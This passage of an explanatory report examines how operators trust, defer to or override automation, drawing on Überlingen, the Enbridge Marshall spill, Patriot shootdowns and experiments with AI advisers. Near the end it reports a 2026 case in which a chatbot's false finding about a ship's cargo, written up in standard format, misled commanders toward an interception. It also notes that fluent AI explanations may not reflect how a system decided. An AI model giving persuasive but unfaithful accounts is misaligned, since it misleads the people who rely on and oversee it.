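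The study shows how crews treated contrary evidence, but it can't show that they reject a system's advice, because no automated adviser took part. If a system had recommended isolating the second generator, a crew that already attributed that generator's readings to shine could have dismissed the recommendation for the same reason. The crew's view would have seemed well supported, because the larger leak was real and the procedures allowed the crew to continue.

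### How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Operators may also overrule a system because it has been wrong before. Each time they check an alarm and find nothing wrong, they have more reason to expect the next one to be false. After enough false alarms, they may respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 laboratory study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true.

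Matching responses to reliability in this way works badly. Say a leak detector raises 50 alarms a month and ten are real. An operator who checks one alarm in five, picked at random, can expect to find only two of the ten leaks. If a check costs $100 and finding a leak early saves $10,000, checking every alarm is worthwhile if more than one in 100 is real. Here one in five is real, so the operator should check them all.

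The habit is also hard to unlearn, because an operator who ignores an alarm instead of checking it may find out whether it was true only if something goes wrong. At the gas plant, an operator who has seen the controller divert the flow five times because of a bad sensor could easily reverse the sixth diversion without looking at the vessel.

False alarms do not always have this effect on professionals. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts at five American air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. These controllers could see the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the alert sounded. An operator who relies on a single detector for a buried pipe has no such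 independent view and is probably more susceptible to the effect.

### The Überlingen collision

A crew overruled a correct automatic instruction near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. As a result, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, 69 people died on the airliner and two on the cargo aircraft.

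Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The aircraft were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet, and the controller in Zurich noticed too late to keep them the required distance apart. TCAS warned of traffic 50 seconds before the collision. The controller then told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began descending. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend and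 the Tupolev's crew to climb.

The Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and started down. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system said to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories on his screen, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev kept descending, even when TCAS called for a faster climb eight seconds before the collision.

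AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), which gives an account from before the official findings, puts the TCAS advisory before the controller's first instruction. The BFU puts the instruction first, which affects how one sees the crew's decision. On the BFU's account, the crew were already carrying out a plan from a person with authority over their flight path when TCAS contradicted it.

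The crew's choice was wrong but not clearly unreasonable. They did not know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend too. The BFU also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air navigation company had for years tolerated leaving a single controller on duty at quiet times of night. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller, the aircraft might have stayed apart.

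A rule on precedence can prevent that. The bureau's analysis, in the same *Investigation Report May 2004*, allows only one procedure, in which the crew follows the resolution advisory without delay and tells the controller so. Stopping to settle the conflict with the controller could use up the time left to avoid a collision. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page for pilots, confirms that the International Civil Aviation Organization now also puts TCAS advisories ahead of controllers' instructions. Pilots may still disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft.

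The rule has not ended the problem. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators blamed a controller's clearance for bringing them together, according to a summary of the findings reproduced in a forum post (Squawk7777, 2013). One crew had first followed the TCAS advisory, then gone back to following the controller.

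Control rooms can't apply this rule to every autonomous system. TCAS deals with one well-defined hazard, has only seconds to work, and gives advice that is safe partly because the other crew is following it too. The same reasoning supports letting an automatic shutdown override a supervisor's instruction when a known limit is about to be crossed, but it gives much weaker support for deferring to an autonomous gas plant controller that departs from the shift plan for reasons nobody specified in advance.

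## How the system's own report and explanation change the response

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew might have seen why descending was dangerous if they had known that the Boeing's crew had a TCAS instruction to descend. What a system reports about its action affects how well an operator can judge that action, but a longer report does not necessarily give the operator more to check.

### Four reports of the same diversion

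Suppose the gas plant's vessel has two temperature sensors on its wall, and the controller diverted the flow because the reading from sensor 1 was rising. The controller could report this in at least four ways.

| Kind of report | What the operator sees at 03:10 | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare alarm** | "Vessel A: low flow." | Whether the flow is really low |
| **Action taken** | "Controller diverted flow from vessel A to vessel B." | Whether the valves and flows match the message, and whether the shift plan allows the diversion |
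| **Action with data** | "Controller diverted flow from vessel A to vessel B. Wall sensor 1: 61 °C, up 9 °C in 20 minutes. Wall sensor 2: 52 °C, steady. Alarm limit: 75 °C." | All of that, plus whether the sensors agree and whether the rise justifies the diversion |
| **Fluent account** | "The controller diverted flow away from vessel A as a precaution. The wall temperature is climbing steadily, which suggests early damage to the lining. Acting now avoids a longer shutdown later." | Whether the temperature is climbing, if the operator looks it up; whether the lining is damaged, only by inspection |

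With only an alarm, the operator doesn't know that the controller did anything. They may look for a leak or a failed pump, or reopen the valve and accidentally override the controller. A report of the controller's action prevents that mistake and lets the operator compare the diversion with the plan, but it gives them no reason to prefer one to the other.

The sensors disagree. Sensor 1 may have drifted, or the vessel may have a hot spot that sensor 2 is too far away to detect. The operator can send the technician to measure the wall with a handheld thermometer.

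The fluent account leaves out sensor 2, so an operator who relies on it may never learn of the disagreement. But it gives a possible cause and a forecast, which the data alone do not. An operator who doesn't know what a rise of 9 °C means could easily ignore the bare numbers. A report with both the readings and the suspected cause would probably be the most useful, if the operator had time to read it.

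### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Human factors researchers call automation transparent when its display shows what it is doing and why. Engineers in some other fields use the same word for automation that works so smoothly the user never notices it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear plants, calls the first kind "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through" transparency. It uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how dangerous it can be to choose the wrong kind.

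Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was pointing too steeply upwards. The crew manual did not mention MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was acting. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed after the pilots struggled against it. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failures, but the light would not have shown when the software was moving the controls.

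Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that automation should report everything. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, saves thousands of lives a year by correcting skids. It does this silently, and a driver in the middle of a skid would have little use for a message about it.

Results from nuclear studies are mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency may be a powerful way to compensate for hidden automation of individual components. They warned designers not to assume that it also works for automation that behaves more like an agent. In a 2009 experiment at the Halden simulator in Norway, showing operators more of the automation's workings overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks.

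The difference may be due to the amount of information involved. A display can explain in a few words why a single valve is closing, but it must show far more to explain an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps. The gas plant's controller is more like an agent than a component, so the encouraging result for components may not apply to it.

A model from US military research divides the information a transparent display should contain into three levels: what the system is doing and plans to do, why, and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on the model, most of which used military tasks such as supervising robots. More transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but it had little consistent effect on workload and little or no effect on situation awareness. Different experiments also put different information at the same level, which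 makes it hard to say what they tested.

Results from a task with uninhabited vehicles are more encouraging. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a more transparent display helped participants agree or disagree with automated advice more accurately, decide faster and feel less workload. When their trust seemed misplaced, feedback told them to slow down and check the display, but this did not make them more accurate. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency improved accuracy, but that letting people choose how much to see brought no further benefit. By contrast, the level of explanation had no overall effect on the air traffic controllers in the 2022 study of personalised advice.

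### Guidance on paper, on screen and from an AI system

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment to a process control room, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering in Turin, were in four groups. One group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. Another had paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority. The other two had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of them also had an AI adviser. After up to 45 minutes of training, each participant dealt with three faults, such as a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank.

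The adviser combined two models. One, a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge, identified the fault and the relevant procedure step. The other, trained by trial and error, suggested an exact control setting. If that setting fell outside the first model's range, the participant saw only the range. A box on the screen showed the likely cause and a short list of actions, sometimes before any alarm sounded.

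Participants with the AI adviser and participants with only on-screen procedures did not differ significantly in how helpful they rated their procedures. For the second fault, the group with paper procedures and ranked alarms gave the highest rating, 4.57 (apparently out of 5), compared with 3.98 for the AI group. These ratings are a poor measure of the adviser, though, because some people in the AI group did not use the on-screen procedures.

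*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared operators' performance with and without the adviser. The 47 participants appear to be the two groups with on-screen procedures. Those with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and reported a lower workload. But plant outcomes, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

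The adviser was less helpful when many alarms sounded at once. The recommended cooling setting kept changing abruptly, and participants found it hard to follow. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. This is a problem for any system in which a person must carry out rapidly changing instructions by hand.

The adviser's effect on situation awareness is unclear. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that the adviser increased it, but in their own comparison the group with the adviser scored lower. They also seem to have asked the two groups partly different questions. They asked people without the adviser which alarm needed attention first, and people with it what the AI's suggestion was about. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the adviser made anyone less aware of the plant.

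*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 participants, probably from the same experiment. People with the adviser had smaller pupils, which the researchers took as a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Since the papers appear to share participants, their agreement on workload should not count as independent confirmation.

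The researchers don't describe deliberately giving anyone wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal and counted any deviation from them as an error, so a participant who rightly rejected a bad recommendation would have scored poorly. The experiment is useful evidence about how people work with good guidance, but it can't show whether they would defer to bad guidance.

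*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, reports that many participants in the experiment preferred the written procedures to the AI, and that some used the AI only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI and kept to the procedures, even though the AI's advice was presumably sound. The paper does not report how many people did this.

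### How a reason can expose an error or hide it

A reason helps when it gives the operator a specific claim to check. If the gas plant's controller reports that it acted on wall sensor 1, the operator can compare that sensor with its neighbour instead of searching through several hundred readings. Without that clue, an operator with only a few minutes might not find the faulty sensor in time.

Giving operators a reason can also lead them to stop investigating too early. An operator who reads that the wall temperature is climbing may open the trend for sensor 1, see it climbing and think they have verified the explanation. They have confirmed only that the controller reported its input correctly, and they still don't know whether the wall is getting hotter.

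The effort needed to check the system's output probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that doctors gain more from an AI system that marks a spot on a scan than from one that gives a diagnosis in fluent language, because they can inspect the spot in a moment. Checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no study in his review tested it directly.

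Researchers need to measure how often people accept right and wrong advice separately to tell a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one. A helpful explanation should reduce acceptance of wrong advice without much reducing acceptance of right advice, while a persuasive one raises both. The following invented figures assume that the system is right 95% of the time and that anyone who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing.

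| Report | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 90% | 50% | 88.0% |
| Action with data | 92% | 20% | 91.4% |
| Fluent account | 97% | 75% | 93.4% |

Operators make correct decisions most often when they read the fluent account, even though they then accept three-quarters of the wrong advice. A reader who saw only overall accuracy would choose it. But in 1,000 decisions, operators would wrongly follow the system about 38 times with the fluent account and 10 times with the data. They would wrongly override it about 29 times with the fluent account and 76 times with the data. The data are therefore the better choice if wrongly following the system does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

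Researchers could also give some participants an equally fluent account that contains no relevant facts. If acceptance rises just as much, participants are responding to the wording rather than the evidence.

### Wrong advice in fluent language

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For some physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions.

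The trial shows that trained people can still be vulnerable to a model's errors. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every physician had received it, or that fluent wording caused the harm, because no physician received the same errors as a bare diagnosis.

In another trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not establish which.

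In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a pump and a filter cost $110 together and the pump costs $100 more than the filter, many people first think the filter costs $10, but it costs $5.

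Shaw and Nave argue that AI now acts as a third system of thought. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Results from puzzles can't establish such a broad claim. Cognitive surrender also overlaps heavily with automation bias, and drifting attention could explain much of cognitive surrender without a new system of thought.

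The puzzles differ from control-room work in ways that could change the result in either direction. Checking the price of the filter takes only simple arithmetic, whereas an operator may need a reading that is not on the screen. But operators also have more reason to check, because they know their plant, have colleagues to consult and bear responsibility for the outcome.

None of these experiments tested a language model in a control room. The formaldehyde plant's AI adviser was not a language model, and the physicians worked on written cases without a live process to manage. Researchers therefore still don't know how a licensed crew would respond to a fluent but wrong account of a valve movement.

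### Why the system's account is not independent evidence

An operator who doubts the diversion might ask the controller to explain it. The explanation would normally be based on the same sensor readings as the diversion, and perhaps generated by the same software, so asking again would not provide an independent check. If sensor 1 has drifted, the action, the sensor's data and the explanation will all be consistent but wrong.

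A plausible account is evidence for an action only if it is more likely to appear when the action is right than when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the system is right in 92% of disagreements, or odds of 11 to 1. Suppose it gives a plausible account for 95% of its right actions and 90% of its wrong ones. Reading such an account raises the odds only to 11 × 0.95/0.90, or about 11.6 to 1. The chance that the system is right is still about 92%, though the operator may feel much more confident.

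The system's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its decision. Sánchez points out that many AI explanations are computed after the system has produced its answer and only approximate the original computation. Small changes in the input can alter these explanations, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same answer.

A false explanation can also make an operator reject a correct action. Suppose the controller diverted the flow under a simple rule triggered by rising temperature, and a language model then attributed the rise to lining damage. If the technician finds the lining intact, the operator may reverse the diversion, even though the vessel is overheating for another reason.

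Some models are simple enough for people to read their reasoning directly, so the explanation is faithful. But it shows only what the system did with its data, and the data may be wrong. The formaldehyde plant's adviser had the same limit. Its probabilistic model could catch an unreasonable setting from the adviser's other model, but both relied on readings from the same process, so a bad sensor could have caused errors in both.

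The technician's handheld thermometer does not depend on the controller's sensors, so its reading can count as an independent check. The controller's account can still help the technician decide where to point the thermometer.

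## Authority among technicians, supervisors, managers and the system

Suppose the gas plant's technician holds the thermometer against the wall beside sensor 1 and it shows 52 °C, while the sensor reads 61 °C. The controller has probably acted on a bad reading. The technician has no authority to reverse the diversion, so the finding will matter only if someone with that authority hears and believes it.

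### How rank changes a warning

The technician radios the operator, who tells the shift supervisor, who may phone the plant manager. Each person in this chain has more authority than the one before but less direct evidence. The technician has measured the wall, and the operator can compare the trends from both sensors. The supervisor may see only a one-line summary that the controller diverted the flow as a precaution, and the manager hears two sentences over the phone at 03:20.

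Rank also affects how people word a warning. The technician might tell another technician that sensor 1 is broken, but ask the supervisor whether its reading looks a bit high. The supervisor could easily mistake that for a routine question. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline pilots how they would get a colleague to correct a problem. Captains favoured commands, while first officers favoured hints. A hint saves the junior person from embarrassment if they are wrong, but it is easier to miss than a command.

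Contradicting the controller can be harder still, because management chose it. Managers may have said that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A technician who reports that the controller is wrong also casts some doubt on the decision to buy it.

If the technician, operator and supervisor each pass on a sound warning clearly four times out of five, it reaches the manager intact only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). A specific message such as "Handheld reads 52 beside sensor 1" is harder to weaken along the way than "the wall seems fine to me."

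### The authority gradient and crew resource management

The idea of an authority gradient comes from aviation, where the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards wrote in the 1970s of a "trans-cockpit authority gradient" between captain and first officer. The first officer will not correct the captain if the gradient is too steep, but it may be unclear who decides if it is too shallow.

The best-known example is the runway collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. A KLM captain began his take-off in fog without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. The captain answered emphatically that the aircraft was clear of it, and nobody in the cockpit questioned him further.

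Experiments and surveys of airline crews suggest that people often stay silent when they should speak up. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated on the final approach. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. Some first officers may not have noticed in time, so the figure may overstate how many stayed silent out of deference. In 2012, Bienefeld and Grote surveyed about 1,750 crew members at a European airline. Those who remembered a recent situation in which they should have spoken up had done so only about half the time.

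Crew resource management (CRM) trains an airline crew to use all the information, equipment and people available to it. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces it to several accidents in the 1970s. In one, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel, and in another, a faulty landing-gear light distracted an Eastern Air Lines crew. A simulator study by Ruffell Smith then linked the captain's leadership and communication style to the whole crew's performance.

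Early crew resource management (CRM) courses borrowed heavily from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities, which many pilots disliked. Airlines later focused on behaviour that an instructor can observe in a simulator. CRM courses teach junior crew members to keep trying different ways of communicating important information until it has clearly been received. They also teach crews to say what they are about to do, have a colleague verify it, and monitor the result together. Under that rule, the gas plant's operator would announce the plan before reopening the valve to vessel A, giving the supervisor a chance to object.

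Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automated systems, so that people and software keep each other informed and back each other up. The proposal is attractive for systems that might depart from the plan, since software that announced a change beforehand would no longer surprise the crew. But it does not settle whether a junior operator would find it easier to challenge the software.

### Two people at the same screen

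A second person ought to help even if neither outranks the other, because two people have two chances to notice a mistake. Skitka's report to NASA, which describes the experiment with students and an automated monitor, includes a second study that tested this. In it, 144 students flew the same simulated flight, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

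The monitor again made six errors of each kind. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone.

People working alone missed 31% of unannounced events on average, so two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. The pairs missed far more, perhaps because each relied on the other or both relied on the monitor. The sums may also have left the co-pilot little time to watch.

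The researchers also varied the training. Some crews learned that they could verify the monitor's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
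| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson on errors made a clear difference, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. The on-screen reminder had no effect. A 1998 abstract of this research says the training reduced omission errors, but that is probably a mistake. The 2000 abstract by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports a reduction in commission errors, as does the full NASA report, which includes the means and statistical tests.

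Professional pilots in a parallel study, which used a more realistic simulator, also made both kinds of error. False memories of an engine fire occurred again, as in the 1998 cockpit study. But no pilots flew alone in the parallel study, so it can't show how much a second pilot helps. The direct comparison between working alone and working in pairs used students who hadn't trained together and had nothing at stake.

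Neither study shows that a second person is useless in control-room work, where a colleague may be reading a different instrument or standing beside the vessel.

### Whether a machine can hold authority

A machine has formal authority when a rule requires people to obey it, as pilots must obey a TCAS resolution advisory. Most control-room systems don't have this authority. People may still treat these systems as if they did, either because they think the machine is more likely to be right or because following it shifts some responsibility away from themselves.

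In the first student experiment in Skitka's report, students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, only 39 students gave these answers, and they did so after the task, so some may have made the errors first and then given this reason to excuse them.

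In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room first and circled there. Later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, rather than the door the participants had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

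In a follow-up with six participants, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the entrance. Two participants went in, two stayed beside the robot, and two left the way they had come.

The experiment shows that people can follow a machine after seeing it fail, but not that they regard it as an authority. The participants, mostly students, did not know the building well, and the robot carried a sign calling it an emergency guide. In the main experiment, the exit it pointed to was plausible. Some people may have doubted that the fire was real, or trusted the university not to put them in danger. No comparison group followed a human guide or an ordinary exit sign. Trained operators know their plant's layout and alarms, so they have much better grounds for refusing to follow a machine.

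In a 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba, Cormier and colleagues asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. When participants tried to stop, either a small robot or a human experimenter urged them to go on. Six of 13 obeyed the robot to the end, compared with 12 of 14 who obeyed the person. The groups were small and the task was harmless, but the result suggests that a machine can have some authority, though less than a person in charge.

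In a control room, the machine's authority is hard to separate from that of the people behind it. An operator with no special respect for software may still hesitate to override the controller because a manager will ask about it later.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

In a 2010 accident at the pipeline operator Enbridge, the software was right, but people talked each other out of believing it. Trust in machines therefore does not explain every such failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the events from interviews, recorded calls and plant data.

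On 25 July 2010, at 5:58 p.m., Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, during the last minutes of a planned shutdown. A crew in Edmonton, Canada, was controlling the pipeline. Within about five minutes, the operator received several pressure alarms and a severe leak alarm from the Material Balance System, software that compares expected flow with measured flow. The operator told a shift lead, who asked the leak-detection analyst to assess the leak alarm.

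The analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms where oil does not fill the pipe. This can produce readings similar to a leak's. The alarm soon cleared, but only because the flow had stopped. The next shift lead later said nobody had told him about the alarm at the handover.

At 4:04 a.m., the new operator started the line. Leak alarms returned within eight minutes, and there was almost no pressure beyond Marshall. A written rule required the crew to stop the line if they could not resolve the problem within ten minutes. But a shift lead and the second analyst told the operator to keep pumping, and another shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure to estimate that refilling the line would take about 20 minutes. The crew ran the line for an hour, pumping in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia, Ontario, had received only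 71,062 gallons.

At 6:35 a.m., a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, and the analyst joined the call. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The software did have that limitation, but the analyst was assuming the point in question. The supervisor told them to try again.

Several people had reason to doubt the explanation. During the first restart, the operator told his counterpart at Sarnia that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking." The Sarnia operator said he had raised a possible leak with both shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed it, and the Sarnia operator, busy with other problems, let it drop. The Tyee (2012), a Canadian online magazine, quotes him as reacting to the second restart with "Are you actually serious?"

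| Person | What they knew on the morning of 26 July | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Line operator** | Leak alarms, very low pressure, more oil going in than coming out | Stop the line for any safety reason |
| **Leak-detection analyst** | The alarms and the software's limits | Judge alarms valid or false, with no place in the chain of command |
| **Shift leads** | The alarms, the missing oil and the analyst's explanation | Direct the operator and ask for approval to restart |
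| **On-call supervisor** | What the shift lead and analyst said by phone | Approve or refuse a restart |
| **Sarnia operator** | How little oil was arriving | Warn the others |

The operator had the authority to stop the line, and company policy protected anyone who did so. But he had 3.5 years of experience and told investigators that he assumed the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. The company had chosen shift leads largely for their skill with people and did not regularly test their technical knowledge. The NTSB concluded that the analyst, whose explanation everyone accepted, had become the "de facto team leader".

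The supervisor deferred to a lower-ranking colleague because of the colleague's supposed expertise, so a flatter hierarchy alone might not have helped. The NTSB compared this with a 1990 runway accident in Detroit, in which a captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer guide the aircraft, and they ended up on an active runway.

The operators could have checked the analyst's explanation against the elevation and the alarm history, but they did not look up either. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Leak alarms blamed on column separation were common across the company's network, but the control centre had recorded only three on Line 6B since July 2009, none of them near Marshall.

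After a second restart of about half an hour, the operator told Sarnia that something felt wrong, then went off shift. His replacement reviewed the earlier data, saw the sudden pressure drop and told a shift lead. At 10:16 a.m., the other shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because no member of the public had phoned the company, and said he was happy for the crew to restart the line again. Residents had been reporting the smell to the local emergency number since the previous evening. A gas utility worker called the control room at 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

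The two restarts released about 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the 843,444 spilled. Ten minutes of pumping at the same average rate would have released about 76,000. Both the software and the written rule pointed towards stopping. The main fault was that the crew deferred to a colleague, and a habit of stretching the ten-minute rule made deferring easier.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system seems to be a case of crews deferring to a machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes Patriot as highly automated. According to MIT Technology Review, its control station shows the crew the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An officer who sees a missile icon does not see the raw evidence behind it.

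On the night of 22 March (23 March local time), a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's electronic identification query received no valid reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board. The Register (2004) reports that a British minister blamed a "system error" linked to the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. He also said the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

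The crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and they had very little time to decide. The battery's officer could have held fire, but at the risk of losing the radar and the people around it. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. They were therefore following both the machine and the plan, and had no instructions to treat the label with suspicion.

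On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, which was enough to launch because the system was in automatic-fire mode. If that account is right, the officer's mistake was closer to mode confusion than to trusting the system's classification. Between the two shootdowns, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

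In a summary of its review published in January 2005, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the difficulty of combining data from different sensors. The identification problem was not new, and the panel was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support" for a lasting fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

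Operators can be asked to do more only if they have the skills for it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. Their skill at tracking all the aircraft around them had declined. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriots appear to have shot down nine missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a small rate of misidentification was dangerous.

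Scharre contrasts this with the Navy's Aegis system, which also tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. On the ships he describes, the captain approves in advance the rules under which Aegis may act, and the crew rehearses them repeatedly. In most modes, a person must take a further step before a weapon fires. A physical key can also block every launch. Aegis crews therefore decide beforehand how far to trust the automation in a given situation, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had largely learned to trust theirs in general.

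The Navy's practice does not prevent all errors. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but stressed crew members misread or disregarded the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them as if to attack. Comparing the two services is also difficult because a warship's crew lives and trains together around its weapon, while the Patriot batteries had to set up in the desert with missing equipment.

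### A false intelligence report in 2026

The most recent case shows what can happen when the people with authority see only a finished summary, though it did not begin in a control room. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

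According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence, open-source material and details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard intelligence report format. Military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

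The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but the commanders who prepared the operation apparently did not, and they could not tell from the familiar format. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* cites two sources who said that armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials looked at the intelligence more closely, and two others who said that aircraft were already in the air. The officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin.

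Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias. That seems plausible for the analyst, though nobody has reported what the analyst checked or why the chatbot's answer seemed convincing. It fits the commanders less well, because they did not know a machine was involved and were trusting a colleague and a usually reliable format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer quoted by Keating, points out that bad analysts hid their uncertainty long before AI, but she thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

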